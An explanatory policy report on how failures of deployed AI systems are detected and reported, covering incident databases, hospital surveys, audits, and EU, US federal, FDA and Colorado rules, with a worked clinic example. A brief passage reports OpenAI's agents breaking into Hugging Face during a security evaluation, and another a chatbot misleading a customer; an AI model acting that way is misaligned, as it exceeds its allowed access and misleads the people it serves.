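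A database of public failures could greatly understate how many failures institutions find themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2,000 failures and institutions find half of them. If 1% of those become public, along with 19% of the failures that outsiders find, the database will contain 10 failures found by institutions and 190 found by outsiders. Institutions will appear to find only 5% of failures when they really find 50%. If outsiders' discoveries were only about five times as likely to become public as institutions' own, the same 5% would mean that institutions find about 20%. The real ratio is unknown. The database also can't show that outsiders always noticed first, since some organisations may have known about a failure and kept quiet.

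A lack of public evidence of monitoring is also weak proof that no monitoring took place. Mumtaz and colleagues classify 77.1% of the incidents as non-compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule because the reports showed no sign of monitoring. But a news story about a wrongful arrest usually doesn't describe the police department's quality checks. The problem is even clearer with data-protection impact assessments. The researchers found evidence of one in only 0.4% of incidents, but organisations rarely publish them, so we can infer little about how many had done one. The EU also adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so an organisation whose system failed in 2021 could not have broken it.

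An incident database's contents depend on its definitions as well as on the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers only actual harm. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Monitoring successes are especially likely to go unrecorded as a result, because a failure that staff catch in time is a near miss.

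Operational records can give a very different picture. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents, which suggests that automated monitors caught most of the rest. But software can detect that a service has stopped answering much more easily than it can detect a wrong answer, so a hospital or a bank should not expect its own monitors to do as well.

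### What hospitals say about themselves

Surveys can cover routine monitoring that never makes the news, but they rely on institutions to describe themselves accurately. Some of the most detailed figures come from the American Hospital Association's technology survey. The association writes to each hospital's chief executive and asks for answers from whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer.

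Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded. An estimated 71% of such hospitals used predictive AI within their patient record systems, for example to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Those hospitals gave the following answers about checking their models.

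| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Subtracting the hospitals that monitored at least some models and those that did not know leaves only about 3% that said they monitored none. Nearly one in five did not know, even though the person answering was supposed to be the best informed.

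The question also allowed a broad reading of "monitoring". According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, respondents gave the proportion of their predictive models they had evaluated using data from their own hospital or health system. A hospital that checked every model once, a month after launch, could give the same answer as one that checks a sample every week. A small rural hospital could perhaps count a test that its parent organisation ran mostly on city patients.

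Published figures from this survey can seem to conflict because some include hospitals that tested any of their models, while others include only those that tested all or most. For 2023, Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. These numbers are close to the 63% and 44% that Chang and colleagues give for hospitals that tested all or most of their models that year. Including hospitals that tested only a few raises the figures to 80% and 73%. On the stricter measure, testing rose to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias in 2024.

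Even the stricter figures may be too favourable. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used the same survey and found that hospitals that did not respond tended to be smaller, more rural and outside larger systems. Chang and colleagues found that hospitals with similar characteristics were less likely to test their models locally. Both studies gave extra weight to respondents that resembled the missing hospitals, but weighting cannot correct for a hospital that ignored the survey because nobody there was in charge of AI.

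Huang, Lyu and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump that large may partly reflect how people filled in the form. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who built its model will struggle to report a fault to the right company.

Hospitals' adoption of AI has since outpaced research on how they monitor it. In the 2025 survey, reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into their record systems, up from 32% in 2024. The share using any generative AI, including separate tools, was 77%, and 42% of all hospitals used AI to write messages to patients. The paper gives no figures for evaluation or monitoring. The 2024 figures on evaluation and monitoring cover only predictive models,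 and they date from before most hospitals had tools like the clinic's.

None of these studies reports how many failures the hospitals found. A hospital that monitors every model would count as a success in all of them, even if it had never caught a fault.

### What auditors found

Auditors can check an institution's records instead of relying on what it reports. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

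In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post a bias audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

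The 17 violations are potential, not proven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city break the law. The law also requires a bias test only once a year, so an employer could comply fully without checking its tool between tests. But the audit does reveal a serious weakness in enforcement that depends on disclosure. Employers that publish nothing and tell nobody about their software are much harder to catch than those that publish a flawed bias audit, which the department can check.

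The city has a similar problem with its own agencies. A state audit in August 2026 criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list, from March, included a record number of tools. The list may have grown because agencies report more honestly, or just because they use more AI.

Evidence about US federal agencies is thinner. Federal guidance already requires continuous monitoring, but Rao and colleagues cite Engler's assessment that "many agencies lack critical capacity regarding algorithmic oversight". This is an expert's opinion, without a count of the systems agencies monitor or the failures they have caught. Specialists from more than ten federal agencies attended NIST's workshops, but we can't tell from their anonymous comments how any particular agency is doing.

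### Why institutions don't find more

Participants in those workshops described obstacles that could keep even a well-meaning institution from finding failures. One was a lack of correct answers to compare outputs with. The clinic can at least have a nurse read messages from the routine pile, but a bank will never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

Institutions that do have correct answers may not know how bad a result must be before they act. Participants wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review, and some asked whether anyone had measured a baseline. Without a threshold, a busy manager can easily dismiss a fall in the clinic's catch rate from 90% to 84% as a bad week. Other participants said they were unsure what to do after detecting something unusual.

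Participants also said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to check the outputs or when an AI agent works through long tasks. They found it difficult to hire experts or train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have "blind spots and overconfidence", and such an organisation might sincerely report in a survey that it monitors all its models.

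Even an institution that could afford to monitor may have little reason to. Participants described competitive pressure to "move fast and break things", even where mistakes have serious consequences. One said that suppliers have no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. The clinic has a similar problem because it pays for the nurse's hours, while most of the benefit goes to patients who will never know that their message might have waited until the next day.

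Reporting a failure has even less appeal. Participants said that organisations lack incentives to report incidents and that some benefit from keeping useful information secret. Rao and colleagues also note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. If the clinic reports its trouble with Spanish messages, other clinics can check their own systems, but the clinic itself gets bad publicity and possibly a lawsuit. This helps explain why public databases contain so few failures that institutions found themselves.

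Rao and colleagues did not measure how many institutions face each of these obstacles or which does the most damage. The participants included outside evaluators, who have a commercial interest in more monitoring.

### What affected people can see

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that developers and deployers may both be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, so detection depends entirely on reports from affected people. But individuals can hardly see these incidents either.

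The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that people often don't know that AI is being used in a way that affects them, and that the systems are opaque, so it is unclear why they produced a particular result. It also finds that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved, which leaves gaps where people cannot get redress. The committee held ten sessions with witnesses and received more than 70 written submissions. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that people lack effective ways to challenge decisions.

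To trace the harm from a missed message, a Spanish-speaking patient at the clinic would have to learn that software had sorted the message, show that the label caused the delay, and find out whether the clinic, the integrator or the developer was at fault. Each step requires records the patient does not have. Even the police in Fargo needed three months after Angela Lipps left jail to trace the match behind her arrest.

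The committee's conclusions rest on testimony, so they do not show how often people fail to trace a harm. Its main proposals include a duty to tell people when AI can significantly affect them and a single body to receive their concerns. The government's deadline to respond has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group gave evidence to the inquiry and wants new legislation.

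### Does monitoring reduce harm?

None of these surveys, audits or incident studies measured whether monitoring reduces harm, and no published study seems to have done so. Mumtaz and colleagues come closest, projecting that compliance with the EU's monitoring rules could rise from below 10% to above 85% if every organisation resembled those behind the 24 internally detected incidents. The projection covers evidence of compliance, not injuries or wrongful arrests, and it has the same circularity as the original comparison. The researchers warn against reading it as a causal estimate.

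In theory, monitoring should help because it can shorten the time a failure lasts. The clinic's trouble with Spanish messages adds five missed emergencies a day. About 70 urgent messages will have gone to the wrong pile if the clinic discovers the failure after two weeks, and about 900 if it takes six months.

This benefit depends on somebody acting on the discovery. If the integrator leaves the head nurse's report unread for six months, the clinic will have documented 900 missed emergencies without preventing any. In 57.5% of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, the organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system, but typically only after the system had done harm and outsiders had applied pressure.

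A study of whether monitoring works would also need to avoid comparing clinics by the failures they record. A clinic that begins to check its routine pile records more missed emergencies simply because it has started looking, so clinics that monitor would seem more dangerous than clinics that don't. A fairer test would have, say, 40 clinics introduce weekly checks at different times, in random order. Independent nurses would judge a sample of messages from all 40 clinics throughout the study, sharing their findings with the clinics only in emergencies. Researchers would then compare how long urgent messages waited before and after the checks began.

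## What do regulators require of deployers and developers?

Institutions have little incentive to look for failures in their AI systems, so some governments have started to require it. The EU has the most detailed rules, although most do not apply yet. US federal agencies must already monitor their riskier uses of AI, and American device makers have had to report malfunctions for decades.

### The EU AI Act at the clinic

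If the clinic is in the EU, its message sorter could count as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, and AI in a product covered by these laws can be high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before sale.

The Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider". The integrator is the sorter's provider because it sells the system under its own name. The company that trained the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, which has separate rules. The articles below follow the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

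#### Before the first message

The integrator writes instructions for use, which tell the clinic what the sorter is for and how to use it. Under Article 72, the integrator also needs a plan for monitoring the sorter after sale. It must collect and analyse performance data throughout the sorter's lifetime to check whether the sorter still meets the Act's requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, but the Act does not specify what to measure or how often.

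The European Commission was supposed to fill that gap with a binding template by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template. Both are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules take effect.

The integrator can't monitor everything alone because it did not build the model. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the information, technical access and help that the integrator needs to comply. The clinic is not a party to that agreement, so whether it hears about a new model version may depend on the agreement's terms.

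Article 26 requires the clinic to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the job. If the clinic controls the input data, it must also make sure the data suit the system's purpose and are sufficiently representative. Connecting a children's practice to a sorter meant for adults would probably breach that rule.

If the sorter is high-risk because of Annex III, the clinic must also tell patients that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. A patient whose message waited too long would then know that the clinic uses the sorter, but not whether it caused the delay. A public clinic, or a private one that provides public services, must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

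If the clinic controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Deleting them after 90 days would normally be too soon.

#### When the sorter misses Spanish messages

Article 26 requires the clinic to monitor the sorter "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions require a weekly check of the routine pile, the clinic must do one. But if they cover only response times and error messages, the clinic could arguably follow them fully and never notice that the sorter misses urgent messages in Spanish. The integrator therefore strongly influences what the clinic looks for, even though the clinic knows its patients better. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

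Suppose the head nurse notices a problem. If the clinic has reason to think that using the sorter as instructed may pose an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the integrator or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.

The Act does not mention suspending a system for only one group of patients. An authority might accept having nurses read every Spanish message on arrival, but the clinic cannot count on that approval and must also be ready to switch off the sorter for all patients.

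#### When a patient dies

Now suppose that the sorter labels a message about chest pain as routine, and the patient dies before anyone reads it. This is a "serious incident" if the sorter's mistake led to the death, directly or indirectly. Articles 26 and 73 then set off a series of steps:

1. The clinic immediately tells the integrator, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.
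2. The integrator reports the death to the authority as soon as it suspects that the sorter was a cause, and at most ten days after learning of the death. The first report can be incomplete.
3. The integrator investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. An engineer who rewrites the prompt the same evening could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.
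4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

The integrator must report most other serious incidents within 15 days. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for serious incidents that also harm people's collective interests across several EU countries. If the clinic cannot reach the integrator, the integrator's reporting duties pass to the clinic.

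The draft guidance covers this kind of case fairly clearly. One of its examples of indirect harm is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The guidance includes misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, but excludes harm caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use". If a patient came to harm because the managers refused an appointment on the basis of a low score, the integrator could argue that nobody expected such a use, and the authority might never receive a report. The guidance could still change. The final version was due in August 2025 but had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the amendments adopted in summer 2026.

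Article 73 does not cover near misses. If a nurse finds the message in time, the clinic has no serious incident to report, although it may still have to report the risk.

If the sorter is a medical device, the death falls under the EU's device reporting rules instead, and the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A failure limited to Spanish speakers could conceivably need both reports, but the draft guidance would limit the rights reports to large-scale, significant interference with those rights.

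#### When the managers change the purpose

If the instructions allow the scores only for sorting messages, the managers breach Article 26 when they use them to refuse appointments. It is less clear whether the clinic also becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under Article 25, this happens to a deployer in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
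- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The sorter was already high-risk, so the third situation does not apply. The second requires a change to the AI system, which can include one that alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. If the managers connect the scores to the booking software so that a low score blocks an appointment, they have probably made such a change. If they instead read the scores on a screen and tell the receptionist to refuse the appointment, the patient is still turned away, but the software is unchanged and the clinic can argue that it has modified nothing.

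The third situation would apply more clearly if the clinic set up a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients. The clinic itself would then have to arrange the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), write the technical documentation and the monitoring plan, and report serious incidents. Few clinics could do this without the original provider's help.

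Under the amended Article 25, that help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to provide any of it if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could be enough, and the clinic would then have to meet its duties without that help.

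#### Police use of face recognition

The Act is much more specific about police searches for a person in recorded images, a use that has led to wrongful arrests. Police must get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They must document each use in the police file, and they may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the match.

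These rules would not necessarily have protected Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman who spent months in jail over a fraud in Fargo. They do not require authorisation when police first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, which is roughly how the police used her match. A detective also compared her pictures with a video, so the police could have said they did not rely solely on the software. The record in the file might have helped more, because it could have shown Fargo's detectives which picture their colleagues had used for the search.

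### When the EU duties begin

The amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

Sources disagree about whether the duties to monitor products and report incidents have already begun. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* states that Articles 72 and 73 have applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date. But the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the obligations for high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028, with no exception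 for these two articles.

The answer depends on three parts of the amended Act:

- **Article 113** contains the dates. The whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for the parts it lists. The delay for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since August. An older provision had held back all the obligations for AI in products until August 2027, but the amendments removed it.
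- **Article 6** determines which systems are high-risk. It belongs to the delayed part of Chapter III, so the classification that Articles 72 and 73 rely on does not apply yet.
- **Article 111** exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the delayed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. A product sold today is therefore outside Articles 72 and 73 as well.

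Digital Policy Alert is therefore right about the formal date, but the duties appear to have no practical effect yet. The clinic's integrator does not have to send an Article 73 report in December 2026. This conclusion comes from reading the three articles together, since the Act does not state it outright. A cautious company might start monitoring anyway.

The exemption in Article 111 covers every copy of the same type and model once the first has lawfully reached the market. If the integrator sells its first sorter in 2027, it could still sell the same design to another clinic in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. This gives the integrator a reason not to make significant improvements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

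The clinic's duties under Article 26 are also delayed. Until they take effect, other laws still apply to the clinic, including those on data protection and medical devices.

### What model developers must do after release

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must already track serious incidents after release. They must report these without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025.

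The code asks developers to keep gathering evidence about a model's risks while people use it, for instance through user feedback, reporting channels and outside evaluators. They must update their risk report when they learn something that undermines it, and at least every six months for their most capable models. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's parameters.

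The code also requires each developer to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for assigning these roles and concludes that this requirement needs clarification more than any other part of the commitment.

These rules had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not cover similar incidents in future. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

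The code would do little for the clinic because it focuses on dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A developer could comply fully without checking whether its model sorts Spanish messages as accurately as English ones.

### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 focuses on "high-impact" uses, where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include diagnosing patients or assessing their risk, deciding who can receive government benefits, and identifying criminal suspects.

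A message sorter at a Department of Veterans Affairs clinic would probably be on the list. The department could still decide that the sorter is not high-impact, perhaps because a nurse eventually reads every message, but it would have to document that decision.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Afterwards, the agency must keep testing the system and have people periodically review how it is used. This monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen problems and changes in the system, its data and the setting where staff use it. The agency must also train the system's operators, provide human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate.

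These requirements cover both malfunction and misapplication better than a rule based on the supplier's instructions. An agency that watches for changes in the setting should notice when managers start using urgency scores to refuse appointments. But M-25-21, like the EU Act, sets no sample sizes or error limits, so one agency could check 400 messages a week and another 20 a year.

The rule on when to stop using an AI system is simpler than the EU's. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices, even without finding that anyone is at risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt.

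Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, so the practices should now apply to existing systems as well as new ones. It is hard to tell how well they work, because agencies must publish lists of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers, but the memorandum does not require them to publish what their monitoring finds. An agency that has found several failures could therefore have very similar entries in the public list to one that has never looked properly.

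### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long divided duties between the manufacturer of a device and the hospital that uses it. Some software for clinicians is not legally a device, especially if the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Suppose, however, that the FDA treats the message sorter as a device and the integrator as its manufacturer.

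#### What the manufacturer must do

The manufacturer must keep a system for receiving and investigating complaints. It must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

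A manufacturer that corrects or withdraws devices to reduce a risk to health generally has ten working days to tell the FDA. A significant change to the software may require a new FDA review. To avoid a review for every update, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. An integrator might use such a plan to retrain its sorter on new patients' messages, but not to make the sorter start diagnosing those patients.

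#### What the hospital must do

The hospital has a narrower set of duties:

- If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's **death**, the hospital reports it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.
- If it may have caused or contributed to a **serious injury**, the hospital reports it to the manufacturer within ten working days, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is.
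- If the device **malfunctions** without causing a death or serious injury, the hospital does not have to report it, although it may do so voluntarily.

Suppose a hospital discovers that its message sorter misses five more urgent messages a day from Spanish speakers, but nurses have so far caught every one in time. The hospital can fix its own procedures without telling anyone. If it tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer must report the malfunction to the FDA when a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Other hospitals with the same product may therefore depend on the first hospital choosing to report the problem.

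The clinic may have even fewer duties than a hospital. The reporting rules cover hospitals, nursing homes and some outpatient facilities, but exclude doctors' offices, including many group practices. If the clinic is legally a doctor's office, it does not have to report deaths.

These rules cover some misapplication, because a device can "contribute" to an injury through user error. A hospital that seriously injures a patient by using a sorter for the wrong purpose is supposed to report it, but staff who refuse an appointment because of a low score may not think of the result as a device injury.

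The larger weakness is that the hospital's duty to report starts only when it becomes aware of a death or injury that the device may have caused. The reporting rules don't require the hospital to measure the sorter's catch rate or review the cases sorted as routine.

The FDA can order a manufacturer to study certain devices after sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it also encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to measure the performance of such devices in real use, which suggests it had not settled the matter. The FDA can also order a recall and have the manufacturer instruct hospitals to stop using a dangerous device. But the reporting rules do not cover when a hospital should switch off a device on its own initiative.

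### Colorado and Congress

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required most deployers to run a risk management programme, review their systems every year, and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated against people. Those duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them until June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced the law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

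The new law relies more on informing people than on requiring organisations to look for failures. It covers automated systems that influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. Organisations must tell people that they use such a system and explain any decision that goes against them. People can also correct wrong data and ask for a human review. This should help a person who suspects a mistake, but it is hard to tell from a single rejection that a system has become less accurate for a whole group.

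Congress has passed no comparable law. The three main proposals before it in early December 2026 (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act) would each create a federal regulator that could block dangerous frontier models, according to the publication Transformer.

### The duties compared

| Regime | Who must look | For what | Whom they must tell | When they must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
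| **EU AI Act, deployer** (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The clinic | Problems in operation, based on the instructions for use | The integrator and the authority; patients, for uses listed in Annex III | When use as instructed may pose an unacceptable risk |
| **EU AI Act, provider** (practical effect from the same dates) | The integrator | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | The authority, within 2, 10 or 15 days of a serious incident | When the system breaks the requirements and the integrator cannot promptly correct it |
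| **EU general-purpose AI code** (voluntary) | Developers of the most capable models | Systemic risks and serious incidents | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | When the risk is no longer acceptable and other measures are not enough |
| **OMB memorandum M-25-21** | The federal agency | Worse performance, harmful effects, and changes in the system, data or setting | OMB, through inventories, waivers and reviews | When a high-impact use lacks a required practice and has no waiver |
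| **FDA, manufacturer** | The integrator | Complaints, deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | The FDA, usually within 30 days | When the FDA orders a recall, or earlier by its own decision |
| **FDA, hospital** | No general duty to look | Deaths and serious injuries that it becomes aware of | The manufacturer, and the FDA for deaths, within 10 working days | No general rule in the reporting regulations |
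| **Colorado's new law** (from January 2027) | No general duty to monitor | Errors that affected people raise | The people affected by a decision | No general rule; a person can ask for human review |

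## How should responsibility for detecting failures be divided?

Regulators disagree about who should look for failures, and some rules don't require the deployer to look at all. A better division would be based first on what each party can see, then on who can act on a finding and how much money or effort that would take.

### Who can see what

The clinic knows its patients, what happens to them and what its managers decide. If the managers start refusing appointments to patients with low scores, the integrator's servers receive the same messages as before, so only the clinic can notice. But the clinic can't see inside the model, may not hear about updates, and has too few cases to detect failures in small groups of patients.

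The developer knows how it trained the model and when it changes the model or the servers. It can also compare customers, so it could notice if answers to Spanish text got worse for all of them on the same day. But it often doesn't know what customers use its model for. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency study that found developers lack this knowledge unless deployers monitor use and share what they learn. Even a developer that has the relevant records may be unable to share them because of privacy commitments to business customers.

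The integrator has a partial view of both the model and its use in clinics. It wrote the prompt and can compare all the clinics that bought the sorter, but it can't see how the model was trained and usually doesn't know what happened to the patients.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each party can see of the supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little beyond that. In many cases, they argue, nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* similarly notes that the signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud companies, partner firms and application developers.

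Developers of open models can see even less of how their models are used, because they may not know that the integrator exists, let alone the clinic. A participant in NIST's workshops called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A downloaded model at least stays the same until the integrator replaces it. But if somebody discovers a flaw, there may be no central observer who can warn every clinic, so the integrator must follow news about the model.

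### Who can act, and who can do so most cheaply

The clinic can protect its Spanish-speaking patients within the hour by having nurses read all their messages, but it can't repair the sorter. The integrator can restore last month's prompt or change the cut-off. If the model is closed, only the developer can retrain it or repair its servers. Only the clinic can stop its managers from refusing appointments.

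When several parties could prevent the same harm, legal scholars often ask which of them is the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea Guido Calabresi set out in 1970. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics* that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree that whoever could prevent the accident at the lowest cost should do so. In practice, they can't bargain about every possible accident in advance. A court should therefore make the cheapest cost avoider pay for the accident, which gives that party a reason to prevent it.

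Suppose 20 clinics use the sorter, and the integrator shortens the prompt and cuts a line about translation. Each clinic could detect the resulting failure by having a nurse check 75 Spanish messages a week. At 30 seconds per message, that is 12.5 hours a week across the 20 clinics. The integrator could instead run 200 labelled Spanish messages through the sorter before each release. A nurse would need to label them only once, which would take less than two hours, and the test would find the fault before any patient had to wait. The integrator is therefore the cheapest cost avoider.

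Suppose instead that the catch rate fell because new patients at one clinic describe their symptoms in phrases the model handles badly. The integrator's 200 test messages don't contain those phrases, so the sorter passes, and only that clinic can find the failure. Yet the catch rate falls in both cases. A court can apply Calabresi's rule once the cause is known, but the clinic and the integrator must decide who investigates before anyone knows the cause.

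The rule also assumes that care by one party is enough. Schäfer and Schönenberger contrast this with accidents in which both parties need to take care. If *x* is one party's level of care and *y* the other's, the aim is to make this total as small as possible:

*c*(*x*) + *c*(*y*) + *d*(*x*, *y*)

The first two terms are what each party spends on care, and the third is the expected damage, which depends on how much both spend. Much of monitoring also depends on both parties. The clinic's weekly sample prevents little harm if the integrator ignores the clinic's reports, and the integrator's tests can't show who has joined the clinic's patient list.

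If two parties split the cost of any damage, neither may have enough reason to check for failures. Suppose a monthly check costs $600 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If the clinic and the integrator must each pay half of any damage, whoever does the check spends $600 to save itself $500, so neither will do it. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that negligence rules avoid this problem, provided that courts set the right standard of care for each party. A party that meets its standard can avoid paying for the damage when the other party doesn't meet its own, so both have a reason to comply. This favours assigning each party specific tasks rather than a fixed share of the damage.

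Under any liability rule, fear of lawsuits is a weak reason to look for failures that victims can't see. Schäfer and Schönenberger calculate that if only half of all victims sue, courts must double the damages to restore the incentive to take care. Few patients whose messages wait a day will learn that software sorted those messages. If only one in 20 sued, damages would have to be 20 times the harm. Most proposals about responsibility for AI concern who pays for harm, so whether they would lead anyone to look for failures is a separate question.

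### Deployers first

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that whoever deploys an AI agent should be as responsible for it as they would be for a human agent. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries its human writers produce. If using AI let it escape that liability, Schneier argues, it would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. The deployer also decides whether and how to use the agent.

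*Moffatt v. Air Canada* supports this view. The airline's chatbot misled a man about a reduced fare when he was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline then refused him a refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and had to pay $650.88 in damages.

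The case is less encouraging about detection, because it was the customer who found the failure. Business Law Today reports that the airline acknowledged the "misleading words" and noted them for correction during its dispute with the customer. The $650.88 award is also a weak incentive to monitor, since it would hardly pay for a day of testing. The decision concerns only what the airline owed its customer, not what a chatbot's maker might owe an airline.

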